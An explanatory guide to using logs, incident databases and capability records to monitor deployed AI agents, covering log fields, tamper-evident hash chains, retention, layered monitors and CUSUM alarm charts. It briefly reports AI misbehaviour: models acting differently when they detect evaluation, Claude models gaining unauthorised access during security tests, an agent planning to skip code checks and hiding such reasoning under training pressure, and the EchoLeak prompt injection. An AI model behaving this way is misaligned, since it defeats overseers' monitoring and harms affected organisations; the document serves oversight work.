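# Using logged incident and capability records to monitor AI systems over time

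## What are incident records and capability records, and what are they for?

An incident record describes an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to harm. A capability record gives the date, result and conditions of a defined test of what a model can do. Companies, governments and non-profit groups collect both, partly to notice problems in time to act and partly to follow changes over years.

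Much of this evidence starts as a log, a time-stamped record that a system writes automatically as it runs. If an airline lets an AI agent (a model that can take actions as well as write text) book seats for customers, the log might hold one line for each request, with the time, the model version and any error code. A transcript is the full log of a single conversation or agent run, including its inputs, outputs and tool calls (the commands the model uses to search, click or pay).

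Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a Tuesday flight and it books Thursday. The transcript would show the request, the list of flights returned and the booking command with the wrong date. If the customer loses the fare, that is an incident. If she spots the date on the confirmation page and cancels free of charge, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The airline might also test the agent on the same 200 practice bookings every month. A capability record would then state that version 3 got 171 of them right on May 4, and list the tools and number of attempts.

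The main collections distinguish incidents from near misses in different ways, which affects their counts. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of news stories and other documents about AI failures, includes both. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked.

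In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "incident" as an event that causes actual harm and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared these and other definitions and found that most policy bodies, including the European Union in its AI Act, require actual harm, while several independent collections also accept potential harm. Two groups could therefore record the same year of events correctly and publish different totals.

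### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers commonly test models before release, but they also need records from afterwards, partly because tests can miss rare failures. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about nine times in ten. In a service with a million daily runs, it will happen about a hundred times a day.

Other reasons concern the tests themselves. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point out that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model can respond differently to the same input. They add that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so these models may act differently in ordinary use.

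AI 800-4, a report the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026, defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is at least partly in operation. The report covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes figures on how quickly businesses adopt AI.

The report is based on what practitioners said and wrote. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Its reading list grew from 23 papers to 87. The team sorted remarks and excerpts into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column below are illustrations.

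| Category | Question | A record that would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Monthly scores on a fixed set of tasks |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | User complaints and corrections |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Flagged attempts to bypass safeguards |
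| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws and directives? | Audit results |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Surveys of the people it affects |

A study of this kind can show where people who do the work are struggling, but not how often monitoring fails, which this one does not measure. Participants wanted to know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, and how to tell when a model has become stale because of drift, a change in a system's behaviour or inputs after its release. One participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Others said that some kinds of performance only show up through long-term tracking, which can require extra logging and a longer wait before a slow decline is visible.

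### The aviation model and the case for continuous measurement

The idea of a shared archive of AI failures came from aviation, where investigators file their findings in a common database. McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, complaining that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the AI field had no collective memory. Deaths per passenger mile in aviation have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor attributes that fall to decades of better safety systems and training, and gives archiving and studying failures part of the credit for how safe flying has become. The figures don't show how much archiving and studying failures contributed.

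In aviation, an "incident" is close to what people in AI call a near miss. It is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident, which involves substantial damage or loss of life. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns someone first.

McGregor borrowed a second feature from computer security, where a public list gives every known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Incident 3 in the new database, for example, joined 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The archive opened with more than 1,000 reports. McGregor hoped that researchers would eventually use it to show how the rate of certain incidents, such as those involving policing, changes over time. A search for "policing" then returned 14 incidents. The database's current guide, which McGregor co-wrote, is far more cautious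 and warns researchers not to treat the collection as a census or its counts as safety rates.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made the founding argument for capability records in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They observed that governments use regular figures such as inflation to steer the economy, but had nothing comparable for AI and kept being surprised by it. They also distinguished measurement from monitoring, which NIST's later definition combines. Measurement gathers information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring repeats the measurement over time to detect changes.

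Whittlestone and Clark's main example was face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. This single audit led IBM to update its system. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such audits continuously rather than occasionally, because developers keep updating their products and last year's results may no longer apply. They also wanted governments to have early warning of problems. For example, a government that saw AI for cyberattack advancing faster than AI for defence could fund defence before the gap mattered.

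Whittlestone and Clark argued for public ownership partly for the sake of permanence. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held a yearly contest in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves, and each round produced a dated, comparable result. Amazon then ended the contest because, as Whittlestone and Clark understood it, progress had been slower than the company had hoped. The series stopped after three results, though slow progress is also worth recording for anyone trying to follow robotics.

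### From an event to a point on a trend line

Several people handle the record of an event before it becomes a number on a chart. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its AI models, working through randomly selected web pages with instructions to make up example tasks and perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled out and submitted a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

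Reconstructing such an event depends first on the log. A good transcript of the run would include the page's address, the task the model invented, the text it typed and the command that submitted the form. A developer would have no record of the false tip if it kept only a final score for each run, or if its browser ran on a separate server that discarded its log. Rao and colleagues list this kind of fragmented logging among the barriers practitioners face.

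Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Its detection lag, the time between an event and its discovery by someone able to act on it, was presumably somewhat shorter. Automated monitors, programs that read logs and flag some of them for review, shorten the lag but miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

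An editor then classifies the event, and the result can depend on the definition used. Under the OECD's definition, the editor would have to identify actual harm from the false tip, perhaps to the bereaved family or the police. The AI Incident Database could also accept a well-documented near harm. Its editors normally exclude model errors that occur only in testing, but this one had reached a working police website.

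Even when an incident is recorded, its labels can be doubtful. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), on another Anthropic case, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. An AI wrote the entry's summary and the reasons for classing the case as an incident. The entry gives the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", which seems a poor description of what the models did.

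The same entry shows how turning records into a trend line can go wrong. It is dated September 1, 2026, but the intrusions happened between April and July, and Anthropic began the transcript review that uncovered them on July 23. The intrusions would therefore appear in September on a chart by filing date, but in spring and early summer on a chart by event date. It is also debatable whether an entry covering three organisations should count as one incident or three. Atherton and McGregor caution that counts can also change when editors merge duplicate names, even though nothing new has happened outside the database.

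Some harmful events are lost at each stage of reporting, and the shares that remain multiply. Suppose that logs capture 90% of harmful events, that someone notices half of those, and that a third of the noticed ones reach a public database. The reporting probability, meaning the chance that an event is noticed and entered in a given record, is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 15%. If any of the three shares changes, the number of recorded incidents will change too, whether or not the systems have become more harmful.

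### Fast detection and steady measurement

Someone who wants to stop a problem this week needs a monitor that is fast and has high recall (the share of real cases it finds). Some false alarms are tolerable, but precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) still matters because a person has to check the alerts. It makes sense to switch to a better monitor as soon as one is available.

A monitoring system that misses many cases can still show whether a problem is worse than it was five years ago, provided that it misses about the same share each year. The CDC, the US public health agency, made this point about disease in its 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems. A system with low sensitivity, the medical term for recall, can still follow trends "as long as the sensitivity remains reasonably constant over time". Heightened awareness, new diagnostic tests and changed methods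 all alter sensitivity. The guidelines also describe how Minnesota began to distinguish subtypes of a dangerous *E. coli* strain and so detected outbreaks that would otherwise have gone unrecognised. This was good for public health, but such changes make it hard to compare one year's outbreak count with the last.

In a hypothetical case, a company's agents complete a million runs a month. In April, the company fixes a fault, which reduces the number of harmful runs, and also installs a better monitor.

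| Month | Runs | Harmful runs | Monitor's recall | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,000,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| April | 1,000,000 | 60 | 80% | 48 |

The true harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure, which here is the number of runs in which harm could have occurred. It has fallen by 40%, but the recorded rate has risen by 60%. A manager who sees only the last column might well undo the fix.

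Running the old monitor alongside the new one for a while can correct for this. The old monitor would find about 18 cases in April's logs, and comparing that with March's 30 gives the right answer. This assumes that the old monitor catches the same share of the remaining failures as it did of the earlier mix. If the fix removed mainly the obvious failures, the old monitor's recall will have dropped and the improvement will look bigger than it is.

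Categories become outdated, just as monitors do. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorts incidents by technology and was designed before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the scheme makes it informative again, but the new figures can't be compared with those from earlier years unless someone reclassifies the old incidents. That requires the original logs and documents.

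## What must a log contain, and how is it kept, so that it can be used later?

People usually open an old log because something has gone wrong, and by then it is too late to add a field. So the developer has to guess what an investigator will ask. The invented entry below covers one step of the run in which the airline's agent booked Thursday instead of Tuesday.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
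|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday, June 1, 2026, 14:07:31 UTC | When did this happen? |
| Run and step | Run 88213, step 4 | What came before and after it? |
| Model | Requested "booker", answered by "booker-2026-04-18" | Exactly which version acted? |
| Instructions and settings | System prompt 12, temperature 0.2 | How had the airline set the model up? |
| Input | "Tuesday flight to Lisbon, please", with a list of nine flights | What did the model have to work with? |
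| Output | "I'll book the 9:40 for you" | What did the customer see? |
| Tool call | book_flight, June 4 | What did the agent try to do? |
| Tool result | Confirmed, $212 charged | Did the action take effect? |
| Permissions | May spend up to $500 without approval | Did the agent have authority to do this? |
| Monitor verdict | Monitor 3, score 0.08, no flag | Did a monitor catch it? |
| Human intervention | None | Did a person approve, correct or stop it? |

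The time and the step number both help to put events in order. The step number is useful because clocks on different machines disagree, and it doesn't depend on a clock. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that in large systems of agents, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

A log must record both the model name a company requests and the version that responds, because companies often request a model by a general name and the provider chooses the version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a set of shared field names for logging AI agents, has a separate field for each. In its example, the request is for gpt-4 and the response comes from gpt-4-0613. If a company logs only the general name, its agent's error rate could double overnight with nothing in its records to explain why.

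The system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer puts ahead of every conversation, and temperature sets how random the model's word choices are. Changing either can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. xAI said someone had modified the system prompt. An entry can give just the prompt's version number, as long as someone keeps the text of every version. Sidhu and colleagues also want a separate, time-stamped record of changes to the system, including model updates, further training, new safety filters, changes in tool access and the approvals for each release.

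The input should include everything the model read, such as web pages, emails and search results, as well as what the user typed. The log should keep a copy of each web page rather than just a link, since the page may change before anyone investigates. It should also include the tool result, because an agent can tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the booking system returned an error. Ezell and colleagues would also record the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before and after the agent used it. They note that even a full set of browser screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent had accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

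A record of permissions helps investigators tell whether an agent exceeded its permissions or was given too many. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An investigator would want to know what the agent was allowed to change, and whether it was using the user's credentials, the developer's, or those of an account it had created itself.

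The monitor's score belongs in the log even when the monitor raised no flag. If someone later finds that a run was harmful, a score just under the alert threshold suggests that the threshold should be lower, while a very low score, such as 0.08, suggests that the monitor can't recognise this kind of failure. Human interventions belong in the log too, but they are easy to leave out because they often happen in a different program. If an employee stops a bad payment and nobody logs the intervention, the agent will later seem to have behaved well in that run.

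### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

A company that records only failures can't calculate a harm rate. Suppose the airline finds 12 wrong-date bookings in June and 18 in July. If the agent handled 40,000 runs in June and 90,000 in July, the rate fell from 3 to 2 per 10,000, although the number of customers with a wrong ticket rose by half.

Finding causes also requires records of uneventful runs. Suppose 15 of July's 18 errors involved customers writing in Spanish. That would suggest a fault in how the agent handles Spanish dates if few of the airline's customers wrote in Spanish, but if five-sixths of them did, 15 is the number to expect by chance. The airline therefore has to know how many ordinary runs were in Spanish, and how many involved each model version, tool and type of task.

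These counts take up almost no space and can be kept after the transcripts are deleted, since a daily table of runs by version, language and tool contains no conversation text. But someone has to choose the categories beforehand. If the cause turns out to be that customers were using a particular phone app, and nobody counted runs by app, the table won't show it.

### Tracing an incident to its cause

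Ezell and colleagues offer a more systematic way to decide what to log. They borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. The table applies their scheme to the wrong booking, with invented examples of possible causes in the third column.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible cause of the wrong booking | Records that bear on it |
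|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to users and tools) | The system prompt tells the agent to prefer the cheapest flight of the week | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation and change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in a particular use | The search tool lists Thursday's flights under "Tuesday" | User requests, outside material, and the tool's version, state and errors |
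| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or carry out an action | The model has the right list but picks the wrong row | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

The model's reasoning, its actions and basic data such as timestamps can help investigate all three kinds of cause. Each possible cause needs a different repair, and if the log recorded only "wrong date", the airline could not tell which repair to make. The categories can overlap. Ezell and colleagues say a badly specified training goal could count as a system factor or a contextual one, depending on which repair the analyst has in mind. They use "cognitive error" as a label for visible behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

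Ezell and colleagues try the scheme on EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell's team could tell from public information that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious input and the harmful output. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the emails, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. To judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, they would also need the change log for its defences.

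Even a developer with all its own records may not find a clear cause of an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the flattery.

A model's written reasoning is valuable evidence but can mislead. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding that penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning against the tool calls, which record what the agent did.

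Another way to test an explanation is to run the agent again with one thing changed. This requires the same model version, scaffolding and settings, including the random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices). Even then, results may differ between runs, so one successful rerun doesn't rule out a cause. Developers also can't rerun an incident if they have deleted the model version involved.

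Ezell and colleagues would include the exact version, harmless settings and a list of tools in every incident report. The developer would keep the complete logs and internal documents for investigators who ask. Investigators can use the scheme to decide where to look, but Ezell and colleagues did not test whether different people using it on the same incident would reach the same conclusion. If their conclusions differ, a chart of causes over several years could change simply because new analysts took over.

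### Shared formats for logs and test results

If companies name their log fields differently, nobody can combine their logs without translating the names first. OpenTelemetry, an open project for software monitoring, tries to prevent this by publishing standard field names. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for recording each call to a model or tool as a "span", which is a record of one operation from start to finish. The fields include the model, its settings, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and any error.

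By default, tools that follow the standard don't record the system prompt, the input, the output, or the arguments and results of tool calls. For the wrong booking, a default log would show that the agent called the booking tool at 14:07 and that no error occurred, but not the date the customer asked for or the date the agent booked. The default excludes this content because it is sensitive and often large. Developers can choose to record it in the log, or store it separately with tighter access and put a reference to it in the log. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live services that handle sensitive data or a large volume.

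The standard is also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". If an analyst searches for the old name, the number of calls will appear to drop to zero on the day of the upgrade. OpenTelemetry tells existing logging tools to keep writing the older format unless the user chooses the new one. This protects old charts, but two teams in the same company may then use different names in the same month. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release there by August 21. For now, anyone building a data series that spans several years needs to store the format version with each entry and keep a table of old and new names.

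Capability records have the same problem. Researchers have published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, because they used different software to run it. A chart with one of these scores for 2023 and a later model's score from the other program would show progress, or a lack of it, that came from the software rather than the models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) found 31 different reporting formats in a collection covering more than 22,000 models and 2,273 tests.

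Batzner and colleagues propose a common record format that includes the source of the result, the model, how the tester accessed it, the settings, the scores, and optionally every question and answer. The access method matters because the same model can give different results through different providers. The record also includes whether higher scores are better, since 0.31 would be a good score on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but a poor one on a coding test. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of assuming a usual value. Nobody can edit a record once it is accepted into the collection, so corrections appear as additions. The collection therefore contains both LLaMA scores, with the details that explain the gap between them.

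The project has automatic converters for three widely used testing programs, including Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. Other groups can also build on a known format. Transluce, for example, lets users load whole folders of Inspect logs into Docent, its tool for working with records of agent runs. But no converter can restore a setting the original tester never recorded. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records to avoid losing most existing results, so some old scores will never be safe to compare.

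### Joining logs from different companies

The airline, the model's developer and the cloud company that runs the model may each hold part of the record. The airline has the customer's request and the ticket. The developer may have the exact model version and the decisions of its safety filters. The cloud company knows whether a server failed halfway through and the request ran twice. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every sign of harm.

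Joining these logs is simple if the airline creates an identifier for each run and the other two companies store it. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match entries by time. If a much busier service started a run every second, and the clocks could differ by three seconds either way, each run would have about seven possible matches.

The legal obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. According to an analysis cited by Rao and colleagues, logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also forbid sharing. A joined record is also complete only until one party deletes its logs. If the airline keeps its logs for a year and the developer deletes its own after 30 days, an investigator who arrives in the second month will have only the airline's half.

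Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly described a way to trace or monitor AI systems and outputs that other organisations hold. The companies may do more internally than they publish, but a business that depends on a developer's logs should get the terms of access in writing before it needs the logs.

### Showing that nobody has altered a log

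A company under investigation has a reason to change its records. Sidhu and colleagues say that logs should make unauthorised changes detectable, but they do not specify a method. A common one is the hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's code from that entry's text and the previous entry's code.

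In a toy version that uses ordinary arithmetic, each entry is a payment by the agent. Multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the payment in dollars and keeping the last three digits gives the entry's code. The chain starts from 1.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 1 × 7 + 120 = 127 | 127 |
| 2 | $45 | 127 × 7 + 45 = 934 | 934 |
| 3 | $300 | 934 × 7 + 300 = 6,838 | 838 |

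Now someone changes the second payment to $40. Its code becomes 929, and the third becomes 803 instead of 838. Anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch, even though nobody touched the third entry. With a function this simple, the forger could hide the change by also raising the third payment to $335, which brings the final code back to 838. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce codes of 64 characters, and no one knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

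The forger could more easily recalculate every later code and replace the whole chain. To guard against this, the company can send its latest code every evening to an outsider, such as an auditor, who can't learn anything useful about the log's contents from it. If the auditor has 838 for June 1 and the company later produces a log for that day whose last code is 803, somebody has changed the log.

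This shows that the log hasn't changed since the auditor received the code, but not that it was complete or true at that time. If the agent made a fourth payment and the software never logged it, the chain will still pass every check. It will also pass if someone wrote false entries from the start, or edited the log in the afternoon before the evening's code went out. Comparing the log with a count that someone else keeps makes gaps easier to find. If the developer billed the airline for 10,412 model calls and the airline's log has 10,390, then 22 are missing from the log.

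Deleting a customer's message for privacy would break a hash chain that included the message. The usual solution is to keep the message elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. The company can then delete the message without breaking the chain. It should add a long random number to each message before hashing it, and delete that number along with the message. Otherwise, someone could recover a short message, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible phone number until one matched.

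### How much to keep, and for how long

Keeping logs for a long time is useful because problems can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23, 2026, but the intrusions had begun in April. If the transcripts had been kept for only 30 days, reviewers could have read nothing from before June 23.

Storage space is a weaker reason not to keep full logs than it used to be. An agent's log can grow very fast because each new call to the model may repeat the whole conversation so far. If every step adds the same amount of text, the log of a 100-step run holds 5,050 steps' worth of text instead of 100. UK AISI's *Log Files*, a guide to Inspect's logs, reports that storing repeated messages only once and compressing the files better made typical agent logs about ten times smaller. The savings are greater for longer runs.

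Privacy is a much stronger objection. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes, and an agent with access to someone's email may log private messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. A thief could steal any stored transcript, or a court could demand it. Keeping less reduces these risks, but each way of keeping less makes later detection harder in a different way.

A developer can delete logs once they reach a set age. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar arrangement for developers, with a longer period for agents that handle money, make purchases through users' accounts or view content about weapons. Some laws also set minimum periods. The drawback of deleting by age is that records of harmful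 runs that nobody flags or expects are deleted first. The false murder tip in Philadelphia came from an agent visiting randomly selected web pages, a use few people would have listed as high-risk.

A company can keep a random 1% of its transcripts, which is enough to measure common behaviour. But if a fault affected 50 runs, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. A better plan is to keep every flagged run as well as a random sample of the rest, so that the company can estimate how many harmful runs its monitor misses. Suppose a monitor flags 200 runs out of a million, and 60 of those turn out to be harmful. Reviewers then read a random 1% of the others, about 10,000 runs, and find 3 more harmful ones. That suggests roughly 300 unflagged harmful runs, so the monitor is probably missing most of the harmful runs. The estimate is rough, because with only 3 cases the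 true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to nearly 900.

The sample must consist of whole runs, because randomly selected single steps rarely include a full sequence of events. The fields that OpenTelemetry recommends making available for sampling at the start of a call include the provider and the requested model, but the outcome of the run is not yet known. To favour runs that go wrong, the system must hold each run's records until the run finishes.

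**Pseudonyms.** The company can replace each name or account number with a code. If the code stays the same, an analyst can still see that one person made 40 attempts to misuse an agent. But the rest of the record may identify that person. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help outsiders identify users, even when the identifier reveals nothing. The text of a conversation can also identify someone, for example when a user pastes in a whole CV to get help with a job application. Software that removes personal details can miss sensitive material. Rao and colleagues describe research on real chatbot conversations in which such software mostly failed to detect the sensitive content of sexually explicit stories.

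Changing the pseudonyms every month makes people harder to trace, but it also hides slow patterns. An analyst couldn't tell whether forty attempts over eight months came from one persistent attacker or from several people who each tried a few times. Pseudonyms are a reasonable precaution inside a company, alongside limits on who can read the logs, but they don't make transcripts safe to publish.

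Anthropic's Clio uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so analysts can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. Chatterji and colleagues later also reported on the use of an AI system in aggregate. Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and say the tool can't definitively establish what a user intended.

The main drawback of summaries for finding incidents is that rare events disappear into large groups. A summary might show that 90,000 people asked for help with travel, but not that 18 of them got a ticket for the wrong day. These systems also commonly drop very small groups to protect the people in them, so they can miss a new type of failure while it is still rare. If the company deletes the transcripts after summarizing them, it can't sort them again to answer a question someone thinks of later. Summaries are therefore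 better for following broad trends in use than for investigating harm, unless the company also keeps the original text for a while.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some approved business customers "zero data retention", under which they don't store inputs and outputs by default unless the law requires it. A monitor then has to catch a problem during the run, because there will be no transcript to search when someone invents a better monitor or learns of a new kind of attack. The customer can keep its own logs, but these may lack the developer's records of the run, such as the results from its safety filters.

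Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible in such cases, but suggest that strict rules about who qualifies could at least reduce deliberate misuse. Such rules would do less to reduce honest mistakes. Customers who ask for these terms probably handle more sensitive material than most, so the missing transcripts may come disproportionately from work in which errors do serious harm. A developer can still count these runs by model version and type of error without keeping any of their text. It would then know how many runs there were, and perhaps that something had changed, but it would lack the evidence to find out what.

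## How do running logs reveal a problem while it is happening?

A company that runs an AI service usually checks it in several layers, because a check fast enough to run on every message is too crude to settle hard cases. The airline from the earlier examples might have four layers.

The fastest layer is a filter that checks each message as it passes. The filter is often a classifier, a small program trained to sort text into categories, and it can block a message before anyone receives it. For example, it might stop the airline's agent from sending one customer's card number to another. But it has to work in a fraction of a second, and it may have access only to the latest message.

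Flagged conversations then go to a slower monitor, often a larger model that reads the whole transcript. Nobody is waiting for the result, so it can use far more computing power on each case. Anthropic reports that its nuclear weapons classifier flagged some harmless conversations about current events. A second step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running.

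Another program runs every hour or every night and looks for patterns across many conversations. The airline could use it to compare failed bookings by language and model version. Some misuse is visible only at this level, such as one customer making 5,000 otherwise ordinary requests to open an account. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe what they call early research on a method for monitoring agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can start from the broad pattern.

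The last layer is people, such as the customer who notices that her ticket is for Thursday. Their reports are slow and uneven, but they can reveal failures that nobody thought to build a monitor for. Sidhu and colleagues examined 11 developers' frameworks, six of which explicitly described a channel for reporting problems. Six explicitly described output monitoring, and the other five mentioned it only in general terms.

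### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a month and 100 of them are bad. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 of the bad conversations and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.9%, and reviewers will read roughly 112 flagged conversations for each real case. At five minutes each, reviewing every flagged conversation would take about 840 hours, which is more work than five people can do in a month.

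Higher recall would barely help, because a monitor that caught all 100 bad conversations would still produce 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise precision to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about nine of every million harmless conversations.

The same monitor would be much more precise on a common problem. If 100,000 of the 10 million conversations were bad, it would raise 90,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, a precision of 90%. Precision figures from a test set can therefore mislead developers. If half of the test conversations are bad, this monitor's precision will be 99.9%, but that figure doesn't predict its precision in a service where one conversation in 100,000 is bad.

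This is the main reason for the second layer. Suppose the slower monitor keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms, which they can read in 15 hours, but nine more real cases are missed. The calculation also assumes that the conversations the first monitor misjudged are no harder than usual for the second. That may be wrong, since both monitors could misclassify a crime novelist's questions, for example.

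A company also can't use the number of alarms to tell whether a rare problem is growing. If the bad conversations doubled to 200, the expected number of alarms would rise from about 10,090 to 10,180. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 from month to month by chance, which would hide the increase. A count of the cases reviewers had confirmed would show it clearly.

### Cumulative-sum charts

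Once the airline has a reliable daily count, it has to decide when a rise is more than chance. Suppose about 20 bookings fail on a normal day. If the failures are independent, most days will have between 11 and 29 failures. The airline wants to know quickly if the average doubles to 40.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from several days. Each day it updates a score:

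S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - k)

Here x_t is the number of failures on day t, S_t is the score at the end of that day, and k is an allowance subtracted each day. The score starts at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when it passes a threshold, h.

Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula for k when the data are counts. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio:

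k = (40 - 20) / ln(40/20) = 20 / 0.693 = 28.85

A day's count at this point fits averages of 20 and 40 equally well. A higher count is evidence for 40, and a lower one is evidence for 20. In this example, each extra failure doubles the odds in favour of 40.

With h set to 20, five days of data might look like this:

| Day | Failures | Failures minus 28.85 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | -6.85 | 0 |
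| 2 | 18 | -10.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | -3.85 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | +9.15 | 9.15 |
| 5 | 41 | +12.15 | 21.30 (alarm) |

The score can't go below zero, which prevents a run of good days from delaying the alarm. Without that rule, the score would have been -21.55 after day 3 and still slightly negative on day 5.

A much simpler rule, an alarm on any day with more than 33 failures, would have caught this problem on day 4 and would give a false alarm only about once a year. The chart is more useful for a small rise that lasts. If the average went from 20 to 26, the simple rule would take 13 days on average to raise an alarm. A chart designed for that rise, with k at 22.87 and h at 20, would take about a week and give fewer false alarms. The chart in the table would be a poor choice for this rise, because a typical day with 26 failures would lower its score. The airline therefore has to decide in advance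 what size of rise it wants to detect, or run two charts.

The airline also has to choose the threshold, h. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of these methods, explains that a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a change. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a formula for the minimum average time to a false alarm. For the airline's chart, this minimum is 2^h days. The delays in the table below are approximate.

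| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm, at least | Average delay after failures double |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 days | 1.2 days |
| 10 | 1,024 days | 1.5 days |
| 20 | About 2,900 years | 2.4 days |

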